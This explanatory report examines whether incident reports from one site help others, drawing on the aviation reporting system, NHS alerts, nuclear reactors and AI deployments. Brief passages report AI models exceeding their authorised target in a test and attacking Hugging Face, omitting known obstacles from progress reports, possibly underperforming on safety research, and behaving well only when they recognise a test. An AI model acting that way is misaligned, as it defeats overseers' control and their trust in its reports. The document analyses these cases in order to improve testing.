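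A failure in a fleet of driverless cars usually calls for a simpler response than one in a group of hospitals. Suppose three of a company's 1,000 cars drive into deep floodwater because their software mistakes it for a wet road. The other 997 run the same software, so the company has no reason to wait until each of them encounters a flood. Cars in a dry city are in less danger today, but it may flood there next year. Once the company has tested a correction, it can send it to every car. Hospitals can't rely on a single correction, because a threshold that suits one hospital may miss too many cases at another.

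### What the sites have in common

How far a failure carries depends largely on what two deployments share.

| What the deployments share | Example | How far it probably carries |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A model reads missing data as a fact | To every deployer of that version, unless local controls stop it |
| Training method or data | Three models mistake camphor for sugar | To some other models, including other developers' |
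| Supplier or platform | Requests go to the wrong servers | To customers of that service, in very unequal amounts |
| Data, tools or permissions | Sepsis alarms are mostly false where cases are rare | To sites with similar conditions, whatever their model |

A failure can also spread to other sites through people's behaviour. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the 499 publicly reported incidents it examined came from the way people used the systems, and that malicious use was common. A criminal who uses one product to imitate a company director's voice may next call a company that has never bought that product. Public databases don't contain a representative sample of incidents, as Li and colleagues caution, so their result doesn't show how often faults in a model are to blame.

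### Testing before accepting or dismissing a report

A deployer can learn most by running the reported inputs twice, once through its complete system (including its own instructions, tools and filters) and once on the model alone.

| | The complete system fails | The complete system works |
|---|---|---|
| **The model alone fails** | The report applies, and local controls don't stop the failure | Local controls stop it, so the deployer should protect them |
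| **The model alone works** | Something in the deployer's own setup is a likely cause | There is no sign yet that the report applies |

The bottom-right result is the easiest to trust too much. The deployer should reword the inputs and adapt them to its own business, because a model may handle the published example and fail on a close variation. For a failure like Astra's, the deployer should give the model the same task under two descriptions. Testing only one description could show that the work was poor, but not whether the description had made it worse.

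To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a rare fault at least once, a deployer needs roughly this many independent runs:

> runs needed ≈ 3 / failure rate

A tester would have needed about 19 requests to hit a misrouted one in the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault, about 1,700 at the Bedrock peak, and at least 750,000 on Vertex AI. Noticing the fault could have taken more, because a misrouted request doesn't always produce a visibly bad answer. The formula also assumes that each run is independent. Since Anthropic's system kept users on the same server, spreading the tests over several accounts and hours would have been better than sending them all in one session.

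If the report applies, the deployer should test the other company's fix before adopting it. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), researchers added advice drawn from one model's work to another model's prompt. The advice fixed 47 percent of the failures that only the receiving model had, but 21 percent of those both models shared. The model that supplied the advice had not solved the shared problems, which may explain the difference. A fix can also cause new failures. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, a filter that worked for a Qwen model blocked most of a Gemma model's answers, because Gemma often put blank lines before a correct answer.

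Developers can help each other with this testing. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. A company that reports an incident could also supply the test that revealed it.

### When a model update changes the answer

OpenAI's Sol and Astra models failed in different ways. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without the usual safeguards, Sol did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But Astra had the gap in safety research, which Sol did not. A deployer that moved from Sol to Astra and kept its old records would have overestimated the danger of the first failure and missed the second.

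The zero should be treated with some caution. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions OpenAI's evidence partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested, in which case its good behaviour might not continue in real use. A deployer that stops limiting its agent's network access because of this result would be relying heavily on one test.

OpenAI found that the next update, GPT-6.2 Astra, was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This test differed from the one with matched research tasks, so it can't show whether the gap remains. But a deployer that trusted the older model's progress reports should check them again after the update.

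An old verdict can also become invalid while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's 2025 faults came from changes to its servers and software, so customers could not tell from the version number that anything had changed. In one case, engineers removed a December 2024 workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, which exposed a deeper bug it had hidden. Anthropic's regular tests did not catch the decline in quality that users noticed.

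Using a familiar model for a new kind of work can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on difficult tasks for a long time. In limited internal use, it failed in ways OpenAI's existing tests had not covered, and the company paused access until it had built new tests and better monitoring. A deployer that has tested its agent only on five-minute tasks should not assume the results hold for an overnight task.

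Deployers can keep the inputs from each report they have reviewed and run them again whenever the model, platform, instructions or permissions change. They should also run a smaller set on a regular schedule, since the provider may change something without telling them.

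## Whether most incidents are too local to be worth sharing

One objection to sharing incident reports is that they take time to read and most incidents depend too much on local conditions to teach other sites much. The claim about local conditions could mean that few reports pass a central screen, that few apply at any particular site, or that reading them prevents few incidents. Evidence for one of these may not support the others. For example, a patient's fall almost never leads to a national warning, even though patients fall in every hospital.

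### How few reports get past a screen

INPO estimated in 1982 that 3 to 4 percent of events received detailed analysis. Two much larger systems pass along a far smaller percentage of theirs.

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. If a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert to an organisation that can correct it, such as the aviation regulator or an airport. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of over 2.3 million reports and over 8,150 alerts since 1976, or about one alert for every 280 reports.

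National Health Service (NHS) staff in England record incidents in a national database. It received 829,300 records in the first three months of 2026, according to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026). A national team looks for risks that are new or that hospitals have underestimated, and considers some of them for national action. A few lead to a National Patient Safety Alert, which requires hospitals and other providers to act.

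| System and period | Reports | Passed on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS, first quarter of operation | 1,464 | 130 alerts | 8.9% |
| ASRS, 2014–2023 | 928,282 | 1,556 alerts | 0.17% |
| ASRS, February 2026 | 8,846 | 36 alerts | 0.41% |
| NHS, April–September 2019 | Over 1 million | 55 issues taken forward | Under 0.006% |
| NHS, 2023–2025 | Several million | 7 alerts | About 0.0001% |

The figures for the first quarter come from an early account of the system, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The 55 issues are from NHS England's *How we acted on patient safety issues you reported* (2020), and its *Patient safety review and response report, October 2016 to March 2017* (2021) shows that the team took forward 70 in an earlier half-year. The number of alerts was given to Parliament by a health minister, Ahmed (2026), in *Accident and Emergency Departments*. The last percentage is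 rough because Patient Safety Learning's figure of over three million records a year is from 2025, and earlier years had fewer.

### Why a rejected report may still be generic

None of these percentages measures the share of incidents with lessons for other sites, and comparing them is not very useful either.

The systems accept very different reports. Anyone in aviation can write to NASA about something that seemed unsafe, and 94.2 percent of the NHS incidents graded for harm in early 2026 caused little or no physical harm. An American nuclear plant files a licensee event report only if the event meets legal criteria. If NASA refused trivial reports, it would pass on a larger share of those it accepted, even though the incidents would be just as local.

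The entry threshold also affects what kinds of failure readers see, and so how important each kind seems. In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) looked for failures of digital controls in two American databases. Software played a part in 20 of the 43 failures (47 percent) they found among licensee event reports from 2016 to 2023. In INPO's database, which also includes routine equipment problems, it played a part in 178 of 636 (28 percent) over a longer period.

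Another difficulty is that alerts don't correspond one-to-one with reports. When several people write to NASA about one event, analysts combine their reports into a single record. An NHS alert may not begin with a report. Ahmed gave the example of a January 2023 alert about portable oxygen cylinders that was prompted by a general concern about crowded emergency departments.

The history of ASRS suggests that screening capacity matters a great deal. In its first quarter, NASA received about 490 reports a month and issued 130 alerts. Between 2014 and 2023, it received about 7,700 a month and issued an average of 39 alerts a quarter. The number of alerts per report fell by a factor of more than fifty. The analysts probably became more selective, or many of the newer reports repeated known hazards, since it is hard to believe that aviation incidents became fifty times more local. Reports that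 lead to no alert can still reach other crews, because NASA publishes a selection in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

The NHS team rejects some reports for reasons unrelated to whether the incident could happen elsewhere. NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance* explains that well-known problems, such as falls, self-harm and missed diagnoses, usually need long-term work rather than another alert. These problems are about as generic as incidents can be. The team also doesn't issue an alert if a manufacturer can correct the fault quickly enough, or if a professional society is better placed to tell its members. It issues a new alert only if the problem would otherwise be more likely than not to lead to at least one avoidable death or disability per 50 million people in the following year, and if hospitals can do something about it beyond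 taking more care.

The team reviews around 32,000 NHS records a year, roughly 1 percent of the total, and chooses them largely by how much harm was done. In early 2026 staff recorded 7,737 severe or fatal incidents in three months, a rate of about 31,000 a year. The team searches the milder incidents mainly when it already suspects a problem, so nobody at national level has judged whether most of them are local or generic.

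Some alerts are very local. A quarter of NASA's alerts between 2014 and 2023 were about the state and upkeep of airport facilities. In one, NASA told Los Angeles airport about confusing markings, and the airport promised to enlarge a painted X on a piece of pavement and move it closer to the runway. NASA passed this report on because the airport could fix the problem, whether or not any other airport had one like it.

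### Older reactors' incidents and a newer design

Finding out how many incidents could matter elsewhere requires comparing each of a large set of them with a different installation. Wheeler and Liao (2014) did this at Sandia National Laboratories for the British nuclear regulator in *A Compilation of Boiling Water Reactor Operational Experience*. The regulator was assessing the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR), a newer version of the reactors that boil water inside the reactor vessel and send the steam to a turbine.

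Wheeler and Liao reviewed licensee event reports from American boiling-water reactors covering January 2000 to March 2014. They included events that made a reactor shut down suddenly and failures that disabled a safety system.

| Type of event | Number | Set aside as irrelevant to the ABWR |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown caused by equipment that other reactor types also have | 338 | 0 |
| Shutdown caused by equipment specific to boiling-water reactors | 86 | 2 |
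| Failure of a safety system | 186 | 4 |
| **Total** | **610** | **6** |

The two shutdowns they set aside came from leaks in pipes that the ABWR doesn't have, and the four safety failures involved the steam supply to a pump that the ABWR replaces with an electric one. The report's summary gives totals of 415 shutdowns and 78 safety failures, but the counts for individual systems add up to 424 and 186. Either way, they set aside only about 1 percent of the events.

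Wheeler and Liao's test was lenient, however, because they kept an event unless a difference in design clearly ruled it out. More than half of the events were shutdowns caused by ordinary power-station equipment, such as turbines, generators and the switchyard that connects a plant to the grid. They had no details of the ABWR's versions of this equipment, so they saw no reason to exclude any of these shutdowns. Leniency was reasonable for their purpose, since an unnecessary entry on the regulator's list would need only a little extra attention.

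It is possible to apply a much harsher test to the same counts. Suppose a reviewer rejects every failure of the two safety systems that the ABWR lacks (42 and 6 events), along with every event involving its redesigned recirculation system (31) and control rod drives (7):

> 42 + 6 + 31 + 7 = 86 events, or 14 percent of 610

Even this reviewer would keep 86 percent. The claim that most incidents are tied to one design therefore does badly here.

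The study doesn't show that 86 or 99 percent of the events could happen at a particular ABWR. A plant's staff would still have to check its valves, procedures and other defences, and would probably dismiss many more events. The sample also included only events that had stopped a reactor or disabled a safety system. Minor incidents might be more local, or they might be less important.

The details help explain why so few events dropped out. Air trapped in pipes was a problem in five different water systems. It can make a pump lose its supply or cause a violent surge of pressure when the pump starts, and neither effect depends on who built the reactor. At one plant, staff found plastic rubbish bags in the tank of a backup system for stopping the nuclear reaction. The NRC has sent plants an information notice about this type of event, even though it sounds like a purely local lapse.

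An incident can also be specific to one place and still matter to several operators. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same instruction at the same spot six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The hazard was limited to one approach to one airport, but every airline that used the approach needed to know about it. The crash led to the creation of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

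Many incident reports don't give a cause, so nobody can say how widely their lessons apply. Liu and colleagues found that, among the digital failures in INPO's database, the cause was unknown for 433 of the 489 involving hardware and 109 of the 178 involving software. A reader could easily mistake such an incident for a local one, as with the missing-phase events before Byron.

### What a review has to prevent to be worth its cost

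Suppose the sceptic is right and most reports don't apply at most sites. Sharing can still be worthwhile, because a review is cheap compared with a serious incident. In the following invented example, a site spends $500 on each review, a repeat of the incident would cost it $5 million, and a warning prevents one repeat in five. The review pays for itself if

> chance of a repeat × 1/5 × $5,000,000 > $500
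>
> chance of a repeat > 0.0005, or 0.05 percent

At that break-even point, 1,999 reviews in every 2,000 concern an incident that would never have happened at the site. Only one review in 10,000 prevents an incident, because most repeats happen despite the warning. Staff could work there for years and wrongly conclude that outside reports are a waste of time.

A lesson doesn't need to apply widely either. Suppose a report matters at only two of 70 plants, each of which has a 5 percent chance of a repeat. If all 70 plants review it, they spend $35,000 between them and avoid an expected loss of $100,000:

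> 2 × 0.05 × 1/5 × $5,000,000 = $100,000

The weakest of these assumptions is that a warning prevents one repeat in five. If it prevents only one in 50, the break-even chance rises from 0.05 to 0.5 percent.

It would be a mistake to conclude that every site should review everything. If 5,000 reports a year each had a 0.05 percent chance of a repeat at a given plant, that plant would suffer two or three $5 million incidents a year. Suppose instead that it has one every two years, and that every one of them repeats something another plant has already reported. Reviewing all 5,000 reports would cost $2.5 million a year and save an expected $500,000:

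> 0.5 × 1/5 × $5,000,000 = $500,000

The plant would lose $2 million a year. The average report is not worth reading at the average site, though some are worth many times their cost.

Central screening changes the result. If 70 plants each spend an hour on all 5,000 reports, they use 350,000 hours. If a central body reads each report twice and passes on 175, the total is much smaller:

> central reading: 5,000 × 2 = 10,000 hours
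>
> reading at the plants: 175 × 70 = 12,250 hours
>
> total: 22,250 hours

That is about 6 percent of the time. At $500 a reading, each plant's share comes to roughly $159,000 a year. If the 175 selected reports contain the warnings for 60 percent of the plant's repeat incidents, they save it $300,000, nearly twice its share. The plant would still break even if the central body missed about two-thirds of the warnings that mattered.

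The need for screening depends on how many reports there are. American plants filed 352 licensee event reports in 2013, according to Wheeler and Liao, and Liu and colleagues counted 1,580 for 2016 to 2023, or just under 200 a year. INPO received about 5,000 in 1982, when the reporting rules were different. At an hour each, an engineer could now read a year's licensee event reports in about five weeks, although plants also receive reports from other sources. But Idaho National Laboratory needs the equivalent of two full-time staff to analyse and classify all the licensee event reports, or about ten hours a report at the 2013 volume.

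### When readers run out of time

The arithmetic so far applies when a plant can always pay for another hour of reading, but the few people who know the plant well enough to do it also have other work. If they can't take on more, each new report has to displace an old one.

Continuing the invented example, suppose a plant's reviewers have time for only 175 reports a year, each with a 0.2 percent chance of a repeat, so each review is worth $2,000. A new report with a 0.1 percent chance is worth $1,000, twice the $500 it costs to review, but reading it in place of one of the others leaves the plant $1,000 worse off. The new report is worth reading only if its value exceeds that of the least useful report already in the pile, which is a much higher threshold than the $500 review cost.

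The reviewers might instead try to read every report more quickly. Suppose they receive another 175 reports, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a repeat, and spend half as long on every report. Suppose they then prevent one repeat in ten instead of one in five.

| | Original 175 reports | All 350 reports, read in half the time each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected repeats covered | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| Share prevented | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 |
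| Expected saving | $350,000 | $262,500 |

Every added report was worth reading on its own, but together they made the plant less safe. The Frontier Model Forum argues for narrow legal definitions on the same basis, and its argument is sound on this point. But the example concerns the number of reports that reach the plant's reviewers, and a central body with its own staff can collect far more than it sends out. The reviewers' limited attention is therefore a reason for the central body to screen reports well and rank those it sends out, as INPO did with its colours, but a much weaker reason for it to collect fewer.

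Time is less of a constraint when a machine can do the first check. A deployer that can add a reported input to its automatic tests for $5 breaks even if the chance of a repeat is only one in 200,000. People will still need to investigate the tests that fail.

### Whether warnings prevent repeats

These calculations depend heavily on how often a warning prevents a repeat incident, which is the hardest figure to establish because nobody can observe an incident that didn't happen. NASA acknowledges this difficulty with its own system.

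Replies to NASA's alerts give a rough idea of how seriously recipients take them. In the first quarter, 108 of the 130 alerts drew a response. An older edition of NASA's briefing gives much lower rates for 1999 to 2006, between 24 and 36 percent a year. Some organisations may have fixed a problem without replying, or replied without fixing it. A few replies describe a specific correction. In 2023, after an alert about a holding pattern, the regulator found that its charts for pilots and controllers showed different directions, and set a date for correcting them.

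NHS England says that its reviews and the resulting advice save 160 lives and £13.5 million in treatment costs a year. In 2020 it estimated that each year's work saved 80 lives a year. Both numbers are estimates from the NHS's safety strategy, not counts of deaths avoided. But an official review by Penny Dash in 2025 found that considerable resources spent on safety work as a whole had brought relatively small improvements, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Do we need to review our approach to patient safety*. The review covered far more than alerts, so it can't show that the alerts failed.

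Some of the most widely known lessons are among the least effective at preventing incidents. The NHS has a list of "never events", such as operating on the wrong part of the body, which should not happen if staff follow established procedures. There were 403 between April 2025 and March 2026, including 166 wrong-site operations or related errors, according to Our Nigeria News Magazine's *Over 400 Preventable Patient Safety Incidents Recorded Across NHS in One Year* (2026). Wrong-site surgery could happen at any hospital that operates on patients, and every surgeon has heard of it. Another notice would probably achieve little, but redesigning the procedure to make the mistake harder to make might do much more.

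### American reactors after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry began sharing reports systematically after 1979, so comparing reactors before and after might show whether the sharing helped. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied 47 American plants from 1976 to 1991. They measured how often plants shut down unexpectedly, because most of these shutdowns begin with a sudden stop that strains the equipment and can lead to another failure.

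A simple count of shutdowns per year would have been misleading. Plants spent more time out of service after the accident, and a plant that isn't running can't shut down unexpectedly. David and colleagues therefore looked at 5,349 separate periods of operation and estimated the risk of an unplanned shutdown at each moment, given that the plant was still running. Their statistical model, known as a Cox model, has roughly this form:

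> risk = baseline × plant-and-period factor × maintenance factors

The baseline changes with the time since the plant started up and can take any shape. The maintenance factors account for how long ago the plant refuelled and how long its last outage lasted. The remaining factor is specific to each plant in each of three periods, and the researchers calculated an average from these values.

| Period | Average risk, compared with 1976–1979 | 95% confidence interval |
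|---|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | 1.00 | |
| 1980–1985 | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 1986–1991 | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.56 |

The risk had almost halved by the last period. It fell significantly at 27 of the 47 plants and did not rise significantly at any. Most of the improvement came at plants that had done badly before the accident. The risk at Palisades in Michigan, which had the worst record, fell from 2.13 times the original average to 0.89 times.

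The exchange of reports may have helped the worst plants most, since they had the most to learn from the others, but too much else changed at the same time to isolate its effect. The NRC inspected plants more closely and required changes to control rooms. The industry employed eight times as many training staff in 1989 as in 1979, and the number of full-scale control room simulators rose from 12 to 71 by 1988. In *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, Rust and Rothwell (1995) treat the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent tightening of regulation. Every utility had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there was no comparison group of plants that did not receive its notices.

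The timing doesn't show whether the notices caused the improvement. INPO was already screening thousands of reports in 1982, but most of the improvement came after 1985. Slower changes, such as training a new generation of operators, would explain that delay at least as well as the notices would. But plants may have needed several years to act on what they read.

Part of the improvement at the worst plants may also have been luck. A plant with an unusually bad run in the late 1970s would probably have looked better later even if nobody had changed anything. Such luck can't explain the fall in the average, because the researchers did not choose the 47 plants for their bad records. Access to the same notices was also not enough to produce an improvement everywhere. At Turkey Point, in Florida, the estimated risk fell from 1.15 to 1.11 at one reactor and from 1.31 to 1.17 at the other, and neither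 change was statistically significant.

Unplanned shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of safety. The first unit at Three Mile Island had the lowest estimated risk of all 47 plants before the accident, yet it stood next to the reactor that melted and had the same owner. A plant can run smoothly for years while its operators hold a mistaken belief that matters only in an emergency.

### Similar plants and shared experience

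Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing*, compared how the structure of the nuclear industry affected learning from experience in the United States and France. American utilities had bought several types of reactor and often had only one at a site, whereas French plants were highly standardised and most sites had several reactors. Lester and McCabe concluded that the American arrangement had made performance considerably worse, while France had benefited from its uniformity.

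The result gives some support to the idea that experience can be local. If lessons applied equally well at any two plants, the number of designs in a country would matter less. But the measure was operating performance. David and colleagues point out that such measures reflect a plant's productivity more than its safety, because many unplanned shutdowns last less than a day and hardly affect yearly output. France and the United States also differed in how they owned and regulated their plants, and a comparison of two countries can't separate these influences very well.

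Standardisation probably helps most with equipment problems, where an engineer can copy another site's repair exactly. It should help less with lessons about a misunderstood gauge or a tool left in a turbine.

### Lessons that keep coming back

If the same failure happens at a second site, the first incident was not too local to matter there. But if the second site had already received a report of the first incident, the report didn't prevent the repeat, which is some evidence that sharing it wasn't worthwhile.

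Wheeler and Liao's yearly figures show signs of both progress and repetition. Equipment outside the safety systems caused 202 sudden shutdowns at American boiling-water reactors from 2000 to 2006 and 163 from 2007 to 2013, a fall of about a fifth. Over the same two periods, failures of the high-pressure core spray, an emergency cooling system found at some of these plants, rose from 13 to 20, though these numbers are small enough that the rise could be due to chance. The figures don't show which incident reports plant staff had read, or what would have happened if they had read none.

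Reviews of digital equipment have also found recurring problems. Liu and colleagues summarise a European review that repeatedly found difficulties with "smart" devices, digital communications and the management of settings. In an earlier American study of events from 2005 to 2015, 18 of 97 digital failures were potential or confirmed cases of a single cause affecting several components. These reviews show that the problems are not confined to one site, but they don't explain why the earlier reports had so little effect.

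Each possible reason for a repeat calls for a different response. If the second site never received the report, wider sharing would help. If its staff read the report and wrongly dismissed it, they need a better applicability review. If they accepted the lesson but failed to carry it out, neither wider sharing nor better review would make much difference. The NEA and IAEA blamed incomplete corrective actions for the repeats they found among the reports from 2015 to 2017, and Davis-Besse already had warnings on file before its 2002 incident. A study that counts repeats without identifying their causes will treat all of these as failures of sharing.

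Deployers of AI agents could measure the effect of warnings more directly than reactor operators can, because they can test for a weakness without waiting for an accident. Suppose a developer sends 200 deployers a notice about agents that pay refunds on blank records, and gives a randomly chosen half a ready-made test as well. Three months later the developer tests all 200 agents, with permission. Of the 100 whose deployers received only the notice, 30 fail, compared with 10 of the 100 whose deployers also received the test. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 31, so providing the test clearly helped. To measure the effect of the notice itself, the developer would also need to test a random sample of the agents just before sending it.
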